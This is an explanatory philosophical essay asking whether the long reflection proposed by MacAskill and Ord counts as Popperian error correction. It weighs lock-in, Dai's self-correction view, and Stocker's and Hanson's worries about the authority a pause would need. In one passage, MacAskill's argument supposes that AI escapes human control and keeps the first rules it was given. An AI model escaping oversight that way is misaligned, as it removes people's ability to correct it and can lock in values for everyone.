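# Does Preventing Irreversible Lock-in Make the Long Reflection a Form of Error Correction?

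## What the long reflection is, and what an open society is

The long reflection is a proposed period, lasting at least centuries, for humanity to debate what is valuable. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then postpone irreversible choices about its future while the debate went on. William MacAskill and Toby Ord, two Oxford philosophers who helped found the effective altruism movement, developed the proposal between 2018 and 2022. The open society is an older idea. Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, used the term for a society whose members can criticize its rules and rulers and replace them without violence. Both ideas assume that people are often badly mistaken and rarely know where. People disagree about whether the two ideas are compatible, because such a long delay may require somebody to make everyone wait.

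### How the idea developed

MacAskill described the long reflection in a January 2018 podcast interview, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He pointed out that Aristotle, though brilliant and morally serious, defended slavery, and that Kant, an early advocate of universal democracy, ranked the races by moral worth. He argued that if such able thinkers were so wrong, present-day common sense probably contains errors just as large. He concluded that people should do more moral philosophy and keep their options open in the meantime.

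The long reflection is the second piece of advice applied to a whole civilization. Once the risk of extinction is close to zero and people have far more knowledge and technology, they would hold off on settling the stars or building civilization to any single plan. Instead, perhaps ten billion people would debate what matters for ten thousand years. MacAskill defends the length by noting that humanity or its successors may last for billions of years, and ten thousand years out of one billion is the same share as seven hours out of an eighty-year life. He compares the long reflection to the thinking a person does before choosing a career.

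He also said that during this period people should, as far as possible, avoid locking anything in, including any one method of moral inquiry. They should pursue improvements that are good on almost every moral view, such as better empirical knowledge, more empathy and more cooperation. He did not require them to agree at the end. If some questions stay open, part of civilization might devote itself to art and flourishing while other parts pursue pure bliss.

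By September 2018 the suggested length had grown to perhaps a million years, a figure MacAskill gave in the Future of Life Institute's *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*. His example of closing off options was people telling the obedient AI systems that run their economy to work out what is right and then do it. He called this reckless, although he is sympathetic to the view that there are moral facts to discover. He would have the systems supply arguments and leave the judgment to people, at least at first. He thought a long reflection was very unlikely to happen, so from early on it has been more an ideal than a forecast.

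The *GPI research agenda* (2019) turned the ideal into a research question and gave the reflection's length as "perhaps tens of thousands of years". The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre for the theory behind effective altruism, discussed it alongside option value, the economists' term for what one gains by keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a plan for settling the galaxy is worth 100 if one moral view is true and −100 if its rival is true, and the two views seem equally likely. Acting at once has an expected value of 0. If a delay reveals which view is true, people can go ahead only in the good case, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, minus any value lost through the delay.

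The sum assumes that people learn something during the delay, and that whoever chooses at the end acts on it. The Global Priorities Institute questioned the second assumption because later generations will do the choosing, and their values may have drifted from those of the people who agreed to wait. Lukas Gloor had made a related point in a 2018 article, excerpted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). Gloor argued that if careful altruists who are willing to change their minds end up in charge, they will already have escaped most of the bad futures. He worried mainly about futures in which things go wrong before such people gain control, so he gave option value some weight, but much less than its enthusiasts did.

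### Ord's three phases

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity should first reach existential security, then hold the long reflection, and then set about achieving its potential. The title is his name for the present age, which began with the first atomic bomb in 1945. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, unrecoverable collapse, or permanent dystopia. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he puts the chance of such a catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six.

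Existential security is a condition in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. A civilization is secure in Ord's sense when the total risk over its whole future is small, so a low risk in each century is not enough. By Ord's numbers, if humanity cut the risk to 1 per cent a century and held it there, it could expect to last only about a hundred more centuries. If it started at 1 per cent and cut the risk by a tenth in each later century (0.9 per cent, 0.81 per cent and so on), it would have a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe.

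Ord guesses that the second phase would last "centuries (or more)", in a passage that MichaelA reproduces. He compares it to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects ran for centuries across many fields while ordinary life went on. Most kinds of progress would continue. He would allow longer for a decision such as settling other galaxies, where the journeys alone take millions of years. People would need enough confidence in the broad shape of what they were aiming at before each bold step that might prove irreversible, but they would not need a final answer. On this reading, the long reflection restrains only steps of that kind, which makes it a much milder proposal than the image of ten billion philosophers suggests.

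Ord sets a demanding standard for the debate itself. When Arden Koehler asked in an interview whether the long reflection would end up looking like politics, he answered that a settlement reflecting who holds power today would not be good enough. He wanted conclusions that people in a thousand years would still accept.

Critics have doubted that the phases can be separated so neatly. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, cites Felix Stocker (2020) and the economist Robin Hanson (2021) for the objection that humanity can hardly eliminate existential risk without making large, irreversible decisions about space, global governance and the enhancement of human minds, which are the decisions the reflection is supposed to consider. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argued that some ethical questions cannot wait either, because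 which risks people should reduce first depends partly on how bad extinction is compared with a permanent dystopia. Ord partly allows for this. He wrote that humanity should take up any equally urgent ethical questions alongside the work on security, so his phases are probably better read as an order of priority than as a strict sequence.

MacAskill returned to the subject in *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022, when 80,000 Hours (2022) interviewed him about it. There he speaks of spending many centuries on reflection before humanity locks in its values or spreads across the stars. The proposed lengths thus range from centuries to a million years. They reflect how long humanity could wait without losing much of a very long future, not an estimate of how fast moral inquiry progresses.

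### Lock-in and irreversibility

Lock-in is a state in which values, institutions or a distribution of power persist for a very long time and people can no longer change them in practice. An outcome is irreversible in principle if no later effort could undo it. Extinction is the clearest example, because nobody would be left to undo it. An outcome is irreversible only in practice if reversing it is physically possible but nobody has the means to do it or could bear the losses involved. A world dictatorship that controlled every weapon and every channel of communication would be an example.

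Most lock-in is of the practical kind, because values and regimes depend on people and machines that could in principle behave otherwise. Practical irreversibility comes in degrees. A constitution that legislators can amend only by a two-thirds vote is entrenched, meaning harder to change than ordinary law, but countries do amend such constitutions. If an amendment required unanimity among two hundred governments, the constitution would be hard to distinguish from a locked-in one. Somebody has to decide how hard to reverse an act must be before it is forbidden. The concept also needs a threshold of importance, because in a literal sense nobody can undo anything once it is done. Ord sets that threshold at acts that could plausibly lock in "substantial aspects of our future trajectory".

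He noted that keeping options open sometimes means closing one, such as deliberately causing human extinction, which would close all the others. One might conclude, he wrote, that humanity should lock in only the minimisation of lock-in. He preferred a softer approach, in which people would delay choices that close off other options or require a large supermajority for them. Even the commitment to avoid catastrophe would then be very difficult, but not impossible, to overturn.

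### Popper's open society

Popper had long kept his criticisms of Marxism to himself because he thought airing them would weaken the forces opposed to Hitler. That reason no longer held after Hitler occupied Austria in March 1938, as *The Open Society*, a chapter from UCL's digital press, recounts. Popper's manuscript on the social sciences grew into a much bigger work, which he finished in wartime exile and published as *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (Popper, 1945), a two-volume attack on the political philosophies of Plato, Hegel and Marx.

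Popper's politics came out of his philosophy of science. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the citizens of an open society bring the critical spirit of natural science to public life, an attitude he called critical rationalism. A scientist proposes a theory and tries to refute it. Similarly, a government guesses that a policy will help, and people's complaints about the results, including unintended ones, are evidence about whether the guess was right. A government that silences the complaints loses this evidence. Error correction therefore needs both the freedom to find out that a policy is mistaken and the power to change it.

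Popper's best-known argument is that political philosophers should ask how to constitute a state so that its citizens can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. Since Plato, they had asked who should rule, and had answered variously the best, the people, God's representative, or the workers. Popper thought this was the wrong question. Decades later, Popper (1988) restated the point for *The Economist* in *The open society and its enemies revisited*, because he suspected that its simplicity had kept readers from grasping it.

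Popper's solution is a government that a majority vote can dismiss. He considered this procedure very imperfect, but the best yet invented for limiting the harm a bad ruler can do, and he did not claim that majorities are usually right. On this view, voters in an election mainly judge the government's record. Few people can devise a policy, but those who have lived under one are in some position to judge it. Popper opposed proportional representation for the same reason, since coalition governments make it hard for voters to tell who is responsible.

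Two other parts of Popper's position are relevant to the long reflection. He rejected even benevolent dictatorship, because it would still take responsibility away from everyone else. He also held that no majority, however large, should abandon the rule of law that lets people dismiss a government. How much else he would have protected from majority vote depends on what he called the paradoxes of freedom and tolerance.

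Popper also distinguished utopian from piecemeal engineering, as Alexander (2024) explains in *We can work it out*. A utopian engineer rebuilds the whole of society from a blueprint. Popper had three objections to this. Rebuilding on that scale inconveniences so many people for so long that the planner needs dictatorial power to carry on. It also takes generations, and the next leader may want a different blueprint. Finally, knowledge of social facts comes from experience, and nobody has enough experience of remaking a whole society to plan it.

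The piecemeal engineer looks for "the greatest and most urgent evils of society" and fights those, one institution at a time. Popper gives modest examples, such as unemployment insurance, arbitration courts and educational reform. If a reform fails, the damage is limited and people can see what caused it. People are also more likely to agree on which evils are urgent than on what the ideal society is, so they can proceed democratically.

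Alexander accepts much of this but finds a gap in the argument about knowledge. Nobody has yet gained the experience, but that does not prove that nobody could. To fill this gap, he turns to the Soviet Union, which tried very hard to gain it. Its planners set the number of coffins to be made from a forecast of deaths, and if they forecast 1,000 deaths and only 800 people died, workers still made 1,000 coffins. He also thinks Popper offered a false choice. Some problems are so entangled that solving one alone makes another worse, and a reformer may sensibly treat them together without rebuilding all of society.

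The long reflection fits neither of Popper's types well. It covers all of humanity for many generations and aims at the best possible future, as a utopian project does. But it begins without a blueprint, and the work on existential security that comes before it is a fight against urgent evils.

### The point in dispute

In July 2020 a commenter named Sanjay asked MichaelA how anyone would stop people from taking actions with long-term effects on their own initiative. Sanjay thought a totalitarian world government could probably do it, but assumed that nobody intended that. MichaelA replied that the long reflection rules out only acts that might turn out to be major, irreversible mistakes. He said he did not think anyone had a detailed answer for how to prevent even those, but hoped that humanity would have worked out part of one by the time it reached existential security.

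Defenders of the long reflection hold that preventing lock-in keeps humanity able to find and undo its mistakes, especially where one failure would rule out another attempt. Critics hold that an authority strong enough to restrain a whole civilization would be hard to criticize and harder to remove, so trying to protect the open society this way would end it. Few people on either side cite Popper by name, so several of the arguments below are reconstructions in his terms.

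## The defence that preventing lock-in keeps correction possible

Neither Ord nor MacAskill sets out the case for the long reflection as a formal argument, but their books and interviews supply the parts of one:

1. People today probably hold some seriously mistaken values, and they cannot tell which ones.
2. Some acts would fix those values for good, or leave nobody able to revise them.
3. Trial and error cannot repair such an act, because nobody gets a second try.
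4. So a civilization that rules out such acts for the time being protects its chance to correct every mistake it later finds.

The argument is strongest for mistakes that nobody yet suspects. Popper's piecemeal reformer fights evils that people already complain about, so he would miss a terrible practice that the whole society approves of. A rule against irreversible acts still helps in that case, because it keeps the mistake correctable even before anyone recognises it.

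### Are present values mistaken?

The evidence is mostly historical. Prospect's *The philosophical necessity of long-term thinking* (2022), a review of *What We Owe the Future*, adds the slave trade to the examples of Aristotle and Kant, as the obvious case of people being confident and wrong. It would be odd if the present generation were the first to make no such errors.

The argument requires only that people would give up some of their values if they knew more or had lived with the results. Plenty of people who doubt that there are moral facts would accept that about themselves, so the argument does not depend on moral facts that hold independently of what anyone thinks. This answers a sceptic who could object that later generations judge earlier ones by their own standards, and that a change of view therefore does not prove the older view was a mistake.

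### Can an act fix values for good?

Ord describes every existential catastrophe as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", but only a permanent dystopia locks in anyone's values. Extinction and unrecoverable collapse end correction by removing the people or the institutions that could carry it out.

Extinction is plainly permanent, but nobody has ever seen a set of values locked in for good, and the empires and churches that tried it have either fallen or changed a great deal. MacAskill's case is therefore a prediction about new technology. According to the Prospect review, he compares the present to molten glass that people can still shape before it hardens. The first rules people give to AI could persist if it later escapes human control, and settlements in distant galaxies could lose all contact with one another, so no argument could pass between them. The reviewer thought readers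 would find the reasoning about AI either bonkers or inspired, and leaned towards inspired.

MacAskill has since loosened his concept of lock-in. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, he finds it hard to define lock-in usefully as a state nobody can escape. That definition misses cases in which powerful agents keep shaping society in a certain way, even though they might be able to stop if they wanted to. He prefers to ask whether an effect could easily not have occurred, will probably last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and should change our estimate of how valuable the future will be.

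This makes the second premise easier to believe, because its defenders no longer have to show that any state is literally inescapable. It also makes the premise harder to apply, because many ordinary political victories might have effects that last that long, and whoever enforces the rule would have to identify them in advance. Forethought's essay collection *better futures* gives some idea of what MacAskill has in mind. Its headings under "Keeping our options open" include preventing autocracy after the arrival of human-level AI, governing space, and making commitments explicitly temporary.

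### Where trial and error stops working

Popper's reformer tries a small change, sees whom it hurts, and adjusts it. This works only if people survive the mistake and can still change course. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, concludes that existential risks call for "foresight rather than trial and error", and for institutions that ensure humanity never suffers such a catastrophe.

Ord begins the book with an incident from 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. A US warship was dropping depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, had no radio contact and did not know whether war had started. He ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On any of the other three submarines sent to Cuba, their agreement would have been enough to launch it. But B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander,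 Vasili Arkhipov, who also had to consent, and he refused. Ord admits that nobody knows exactly what would have followed a launch, but he thinks full-scale nuclear war was most likely. In that case, a safeguard that worked only after the launch would have been useless.

Ord is right about the catastrophe itself, but trial and error can still help people avoid one. People can study a near miss and change the launch rules. They can also test a weaker version of a dangerous technology, or try it where a failure would stay small. Much of the foresight Ord wants would have to come from experience of this kind. A rule that forbids too many trials would therefore keep people from learning things they need to know, including about hazards they already face.

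Popper also thought people were very bad at predicting the effects of large social changes, and the defenders seem to require foresight about the largest changes of all. I think they can answer this, because they need less foresight than a utopian planner, who has to know how the new society will work. Someone who wants to delay an act only has to know that it might be impossible to undo.

In *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, Stein raises a different objection to the conclusion, that openness and flexibility are themselves values, often controversial ones, which future generations may come to regret. A society that keeps its options open is not neutral between moral views. Even so, Stein considers keeping them open the most prudent way to respect the autonomy of future people. It has the advantage that people who regret the openness can end it later, whereas they could not undo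 lock-in.

### MacAskill's viatopia

In January 2026 MacAskill restated the defence and compared it with Popper's approach. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) presents his term for an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. Similarly, adventurers lost in the wilderness may not know where they should end up, but they know to climb to higher ground and look around. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one proposal for what viatopia could be and allows that there may be others.

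The essay is about the arrival of superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. MacAskill expects people to make choices during this transition that could set the course of the future indefinitely. He complains that hardly anyone has said what a good outcome would be, and he thinks the change will be too fast and too large for people to manage by improvising.

He places viatopia between two other approaches. One is utopianism, which chooses an ideal society and aims for it. Since Plato's *Republic*, he writes, people have been confident they knew what a perfect society looked like, and their descendants have found the mistakes obvious. He sees no reason to expect a utopia designed today to do better.

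The other is Popper's piecemeal engineering, which MacAskill groups with the "protopianism" of the futurist Kevin Kelly. He sees a lot of merit in solving urgent problems one at a time, but doubts that this can cope with many huge problems arriving together. One question is whether to speed up AI to cure diseases and create abundance, or slow it down and invest in wisdom, security and coordination. He thinks piecemeal engineering either gives no answer or favours short-term gains over long-term ones.

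Popper did tell reformers to start with the greatest and most urgent evils, but I doubt that rule would settle MacAskill's example. Disease is killing people now, while much of the harm from hurrying is still a forecast, so a reformer who goes by present complaints will tend to hurry. But MacAskill's objection is about priorities, and it does not answer Popper's argument about knowledge. Popper favoured small steps because people can see the effects of a small step. Anyone steering towards viatopia would need some other way to find out that they had gone wrong.

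To say what viatopia would contain, MacAskill borrows from John Rawls, the American political philosopher, who called the things rational people want whatever else they want "primary goods". MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too. His examples are wealth, advanced science and technology, enough coordination to prevent wars and other contests that destroy value, the benefits of trade, and a very small chance of catastrophe. He then adds conditions that would help a society steer:

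- a wide variety of futures remain possible;
- people are able and motivated to reflect on their values;
- collective deliberation lets better arguments win out over time;
- decision-making helps people realize what they value as fully as possible;
- these arrangements are stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

He calls the list provisional. The last condition sits uneasily with the first, a problem he has elsewhere called the lock-in paradox.

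### Dai's Long Self-Correction

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, believes humans are too flawed to be trusted with powerful technology, and that fixing the flaws will take a long process which may fail. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a post from July, Dai (2026) objects that the name "long reflection" wrongly makes it sound as if people's main problem is that they have not had enough time to think. If it were, they could think for longer, or have well-behaved AI systems think for them, and then build the technology. He similarly complains that supporters of pausing AI do not say how long the pause should last or what it is for.

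He lists eight flaws, several of which concern philosophy. He says that people have no workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and do not understand what philosophy is well enough to know how to improve at it. He adds that they fail to notice how incompetent they are. One of his examples is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed after its founder had given heavily to effective altruism.

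Other flaws that Dai lists concern motives. In practice, he writes, morality is a kind of status game, and in most places careful thought does not earn status. People care a lot about power and rank, which only some of them can have, yet they rarely discuss this when they plan for the long-term future. They are easy to manipulate through flattery, hero worship or plausible philosophy, such as dialectical materialism, the official philosophy of the Soviet Union. Because they underestimate these problems, they put too much faith in partial solutions, such as ensuring that the right people win the race to build AI.

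He says he chose flaws that look hard to fix even with AI assistance or enhanced intelligence. Time alone would not fix them either, since a status game might just continue for an extra thousand years.

Dai bases his hope on the progress humans have "seemingly, mysteriously" made on these problems over a very long period. If people preserve the conditions for that progress and give nobody the power to derail it permanently, it may continue until they can justify reshaping the universe as they wish. So he gives the same practical advice as Ord and MacAskill, but with less confidence that it will work.

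Readers disputed Dai's list in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*. One thought FTX looked more like fraud and bad incentives than philosophical overconfidence. The same commenter rejected the complaint about moral frameworks, arguing that morality is a set of rules that helped tribes survive and that philosophers' theories only roughly summarise it. On this view, people still have questions to answer before they do anything irreversible, but far fewer. The commenter thought the real bottleneck was large-scale coordination, which Dai had not listed, because without it nobody could contain the risks or run a long correction. Another reader asked how anyone would know when humans had become safe, suspected that the answer was "never", and called that a non-starter.

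### Ord's reply, and where the two still differ

Ord replied in the same comments that he endorses both ideas and sees them "as parts of the same thing". He found Dai's list a useful guide to what people would have to fix during the reflection. He would add scientific knowledge to it, because people also need to learn what is achievable and what they give up by taking one route into the future over another.

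Ord wants the long reflection to continue the messy process of philosophy, politics, civil society and religion that he credits with dramatic moral improvement over thousands of years. He thinks people could do better than leaving this process entirely alone, but he is wary of formalizing it, since a formal procedure could make humanity more likely to get stuck. He and MacAskill seem to disagree about this. In his list, MacAskill asks people to structure collective deliberation, while Ord would leave most of the structure out.

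Dai asked whether Ord had meant the reflection to come before or after superintelligence. Ord answered that he meant before, and that he thought MacAskill had meant the same. He wanted people to develop narrower and safer tools, such as theorem provers, and to put off the dangerous technologies until they were sure that the risk was low or unavoidable. He added that Robin Hanson attacks a straw man, a ban on all new technology. MacAskill's own statements fit this less well. In the 2018 interviews that MichaelA collected, MacAskill imagined a reflection with vastly more intelligence available than today, and with obedient AI systems already running the economy. Ord would postpone building superintelligence, while *Viatopia* is a plan for a world in which the transition to it has already begun.

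Ord and Dai still disagree about whether security has to come first. Ord would have humanity deal with its current dangers, build good defences against future ones, and then reflect. Dai believes humanity can become secure only once the self-correction has largely finished, because even if people had dealt with every other danger, they would begin the process with all their flaws. They might drift into a set of values and never return, or end the process early because everyone had become overconfident. Either outcome could permanently destroy humanity's potential, which is how Ord defines an existential catastrophe.

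If Dai is right about this, Ord's first phase cannot end until his second is mostly complete, which gives critics another reason to doubt that the phases can be separated.

Ord concedes that traps might exist and that eliminating all of them before reflecting is a simplification. But he expects traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them along the way. He is also less worried that a bad start would doom the process, partly because he does not propose setting up a formal structure.

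I find Dai more persuasive here, and one of his examples shows why. Dialectical materialism took decades to get from books to governments, so critics had plenty of time to see the danger, and many did. That did not help the people who lived under those governments, where criticism was a crime. Slow change is safe only if the people who notice the danger can still act on it. The Soviet case ended in reversal, which counts in Ord's favour, but the Soviet Union never controlled the whole world.

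### Is preventing lock-in enough?

The three premises support the claim that correction remains possible, but the defenders have not shown that it would happen, as their argument also requires. Slavery persisted for more than two thousand years between Aristotle's defence of it and the abolition laws of the nineteenth century, although no irreversible act prevented people from ending it.

Ord would probably say that people eventually reached the right answer. In his reply to Dai, he claims that if humanity removes the traps and gives the process long enough, "we should get there". Ideally he would allow thousands of years, and he puts the upper limit at millions, after which the delay would start to lose an appreciable share of the future. His evidence is the progress people have made over the past three thousand years, often in difficult circumstances when very few had the ability and freedom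 to think about such things.

This is real evidence, but there are two reasons to discount it. First, people today judge that record by today's values, which are probably mistaken if the argument is right. Ending slavery was surely progress even so, but I am less sure about everything else that people count as progress. Second, we cannot tell from the record what caused the improvement, so we do not know which conditions a long reflection would have to preserve.

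Commenters on Dai's post gave incompatible explanations for the progress. One thought that societies learn by trial and error, and that correction "should happen by default" as long as errors are small and slow enough for societies to survive. If so, preventing lock-in is nearly sufficient. Another credited a network of people with different blind spots who point out one another's mistakes. In that case, a reflection that made everyone think alike would fail even if nobody did anything irreversible. A third credited technology and incentives, arguing that rich people no longer need slaves and that public figures benefit from looking virtuous on camera. This commenter took the treatment of animals as a sign that little has fundamentally changed, and called it an "empty wish" to expect the progress to continue.

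People might also keep every option open and still reach different conclusions. One commenter noted that what a person learns first affects how they understand everything they learn later, so slightly different versions of the same reflection could end in fierce disagreement. In 2018 MacAskill hoped that well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. He said that if they didn't, he would begin to doubt that there was a fact of the matter. He also acknowledged that the whole case depends on whether people can make at least some progress in moral philosophy.

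The claim that preventing lock-in keeps correction possible is the least supported premise of this defence. Popper's kind of error correction requires people to find out that they are wrong and then to have the power to change course. A ban on irreversible acts keeps change physically possible, but it does not produce critics or oblige anyone to listen to them. Keeping a wide variety of futures possible is only one of the ten entries on MacAskill's own list for viatopia.

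## The objection that a coordinated pause concentrates authority

A ban on irreversible acts has no effect unless an enforcing authority, whether a body or an agreement, can stop the people who would otherwise commit them. In *The Precipice*, Ord finds it useful to treat humanity as a single coherent agent and to ask what it would do if everyone were sufficiently coordinated. His critics ask what that coordination would require and whether an open society could survive it.

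### Stocker on reaching the pause and holding it

In his 2020 essay *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Felix Stocker argued that humanity would have to make many of its biggest choices before the reflection could begin. He used nuclear war as his example because it is the best understood existential risk. Because the danger comes from politics, he thought removing it would take radically different political structures, perhaps a global government or one dominant power with a nuclear monopoly. But whether the world should have such a government is one of the questions a long reflection would have to answer.

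Stocker worried that the safest route past extinction might lead to a suffering risk, a future with astronomical amounts of suffering, such as a galactic oligarchy that owns slaves. People might realise only during the reflection that they had taken a wrong turn before it began. He compared this to how people now see the environmental damage of the Industrial Revolution. They may be able to repair that damage, but he doubted that they could undo certain political reforms or changes to human nature.

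Ord would probably answer that the new institutions need not be permanent. In a passage reproduced in *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*, he compares the work on existential security to writing a constitution, which sets the terms under which later generations will live but also gives them the means to adjust those terms. This would greatly reduce Stocker's problem if the institutions followed their own rules. An ordinary government usually does, partly because courts, voters and soldiers can refuse to cooperate with it. It is harder to say who could make a body with the world's only nuclear weapons follow its amendment clause.

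The pause also has to last. Ten thousand years is about five hundred generations, and Stocker pointed out that the people at the start would be making sacrifices for people further from them in time than we are from the builders of the Pyramids. He quoted the nineteenth-century Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who wrote that "a goal which is infinitely remote is no goal, only a deception". Philosophers might enjoy the wait, but other people would have to give up gains from new technologies.

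Some of them would also have a reason to cheat. If the first group to explore the galaxy expects an enormous reward, it might be selfishly rational to leave early, just as it may have been rational for the Allies to build nuclear weapons before the Axis powers could. The more likely it is that somebody will break the pause, the less anyone gains by keeping to it, so suspicion makes people more likely to break it, which in turn creates more suspicion. Stocker concluded that if everyone knew this, they would put the chance of completing the reflection at zero. To keep the pause from failing this way, people would have to develop authoritarian institutions that could stop individuals and groups from acting in their own interest.

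Zero is too low, because it assumes that everyone able to break the pause is selfish and expects to gain by it. But even very reliable restraint fails if the pause is long enough. Suppose a thousand groups could each launch a settlement fleet, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. Over ten thousand years, the expected number of launches would be 1,000 × 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10, and the chance that nobody launches would be about 1 in 22,000. Over two hundred years, that chance would be about 82 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the length of the pause matters. A reflection of two centuries might hold with only goodwill and treaties, but MacAskill's ten thousand years would need something much stronger.

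Stocker considered whether computers could make the reflection short enough to avoid the problem. By one estimate, all humans who have ever lived have performed about 10<sup>36</sup> mental computations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second. If moral philosophy were only a matter of computation, such a machine might finish it in days. Stocker doubted that it is, and noted that people would still have to avoid locking in anything terrible during the years it took to build the machine. A reflection that took a few days would need no authority to hold everyone back for centuries, but the people who built and ran the computer would have a great deal of power over its conclusions.

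### Hanson on ordinary change

Robin Hanson drew on Stocker's essay in 2021, when he called the long reflection "a spectacularly bad idea". His own argument starts from the many small, local choices people make, which tend to move together, along with their expectations and desires. Within a few decades, these choices can add up to changes so broad and deep that reversing them would be extremely hard, even if possible in principle.

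For example, families bought cars one at a time, shops moved to where drivers could park, and suburbs spread until many people could not get to work without driving. Nobody chose this outcome for society as a whole, but a country that wanted to reverse it would now have to rebuild most of its towns. Hanson thinks irreversible change of this kind is quite common.

If the long reflection forbids whatever is irreversible in practice, somebody has to enforce that ban too. The enforcing authority would need to guard missile silos and spaceports and also have a say in what people buy, build and invent. Hanson argued that doing this for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a few exceptional dangers, such as nuclear war, asteroids or pandemics. He thought such coordination would deserve the name "world government".

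He then argued that if such a regime spent centuries allowing only the changes needed to support philosophical discussion, it would alter society enormously, including people's attitudes to change. They would get used to a static world of debate, and many would come to see it as proper or even ideal. Stocker had similarly worried that if Aristotle defended slavery because his society depended on it, the philosophers of the long reflection might defend the arrangements their own society depended on. Stocker also wondered why people who had managed to run a philosophy project for ten thousand years would ever want to stop.

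Finally, Hanson argues that if ending the pause required a strong consensus, any small group could veto a proposal to end it. He saw "a very real possibility that this regime could continue forever", in which case the attempt to prevent lock-in would have caused it.

Hanson conceded that people might be able to slow change in a few limited areas, for limited times, to think longer about especially important acts. He objected to a general pause on all large changes that could prove irreversible.

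### What survives Ord's reply

Ord replied in his 2026 comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction* that he and MacAskill wanted to delay radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence or humanity's spread throughout the galaxy. He wrote that they had never proposed banning all new ones until they were proven safe or the reflection was over. Even the radical ones could go ahead before the reflection ended, once people were sure that the risk was low, had worked out a low-risk version, or had found that they could not avoid the risk.

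This removes much of Hanson's case. He is right that small choices add up to irreversible change, but Ord would let most of that change happen. People could go on inventing things like the car and living with the consequences. Because the world would keep changing, they would have much less opportunity to grow attached to stasis. Hanson's prediction about attitudes is plausible for a general pause, since before the Industrial Revolution most people lived in societies that changed little in a lifetime, and many took this to be the natural order. The prediction is less plausible if only a few things are forbidden.

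Still, Hanson's broader reading has some basis in MacAskill's own statements. In 2018 MacAskill spoke of keeping as many options open as possible, and of spending tens of thousands of years without really trying to build civilization in one particular way. His more recent account of lock-in also covers effects that people could reverse but probably won't. An authority that tried to prevent all such effects would have to interfere with a good deal of ordinary politics.

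Hanson's account of how change happens also applies to genetically improving human biology, which Ord lists in *The Precipice* among bold and potentially irreversible steps. Parents could do this without any government programme, one child at a time and each couple for good private reasons, until most people carried the changes. An authority enforcing a delay would have to overrule parents and doctors in every country, because otherwise people would travel to wherever the clinics were legal. Delaying a voyage to another galaxy would intrude much less on private life.

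In the book itself, Ord had reported that some early thinkers on existential risk believed the danger required a world government. He thought that a world government, in the sense of a politically homogenized world with a single point of control, could increase existential risk overall, either by becoming a global totalitarian state or by permanently locking in bad values. He guessed that humanity would do better with "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" needed to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone's future. He considered institutions ranging from improved minor agencies, through a reformed UN Security Council, to entirely new bodies.

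The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) notes in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* that MacAskill also criticises world government, because he fears a world in which cultures become too alike. The two sides therefore agree that a world state would be dangerous, but disagree about whether a long reflection would need one.

How much authority a coordinated pause concentrates depends on how small Ord's bare minimum could be, which depends on how many people can commit the forbidden act. Only governments with large resources can build a nuclear arsenal, so an agreement among governments, with inspections, could cover most of the danger. If any well-equipped laboratory could make a virus that killed most of humanity, the bare minimum would include inspecting laboratories everywhere.

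Ord wants most kinds of progress to continue during the reflection, so forbidden acts would probably become cheaper and easier for more groups, and the authority would have to watch more people more closely. It could avoid this by restricting the underlying science as well, but that would move it towards the static world that Hanson described. Better defences could also reduce the need for surveillance. If vaccines could stop any engineered virus, nobody would need to police every laboratory. Defences would help less with settling the galaxy, where the worry is that settlers will spread their values beyond anyone's reach.

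Ord's proposal therefore probably wouldn't need anything as strong as a world government in its first century, though it might by its tenth. Hanson's concession covered limited areas for limited times. Ord's radical technologies are limited areas, but centuries of delay are hard to describe as a limited time. Some existing treaties suggest that people can sometimes maintain bans on particular acts without a strong central power.

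The straw-man charge does not answer Hanson's point about the veto, because a veto works the same way however much a rule forbids. Ord suggested requiring a large supermajority for choices that close off other options. If settling other galaxies required such a supermajority, a minority could keep it banned while everything else in society changed. How long the minority could do this would depend on what it took to change the rule.

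### Popper on rule by a few

Popper made a similar prediction about utopian planners. *The Open Society and its Enemies, Volume 1, by Karl Popper*, a review published by the IEA, a British free-market think tank, quotes his claim that building an ideal state from a blueprint of the whole society requires "a strong centralised rule of a few" and is therefore likely to lead to dictatorship. The planner has to override people's complaints to finish the project, and so loses the evidence in them.

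The complaints apply to the long reflection even though it has no blueprint, because they concern the project's size and length. A planner can impose hardship for generations without knowing exactly what the final society will look like. *The Politics of Democracy*, a 1951 Partisan Review article, describes Popper's Marx as professing to dislike utopianism while planning his means around an absolute end and sacrificing the present to a supposed future. A critic could describe the long reflection in much the same way.

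Everyone the enforcing authority stopped from doing something profitable would object, and it would learn to expect this. Some objectors would simply want to get ahead of everyone else, but others would have good evidence that the ban was a mistake. Officials with orders to hold firm for centuries would be tempted to treat all the objections alike. Forbidding only a few acts would produce fewer complaints and leave more time to examine each one, so Popper's argument is strongest against a general pause.

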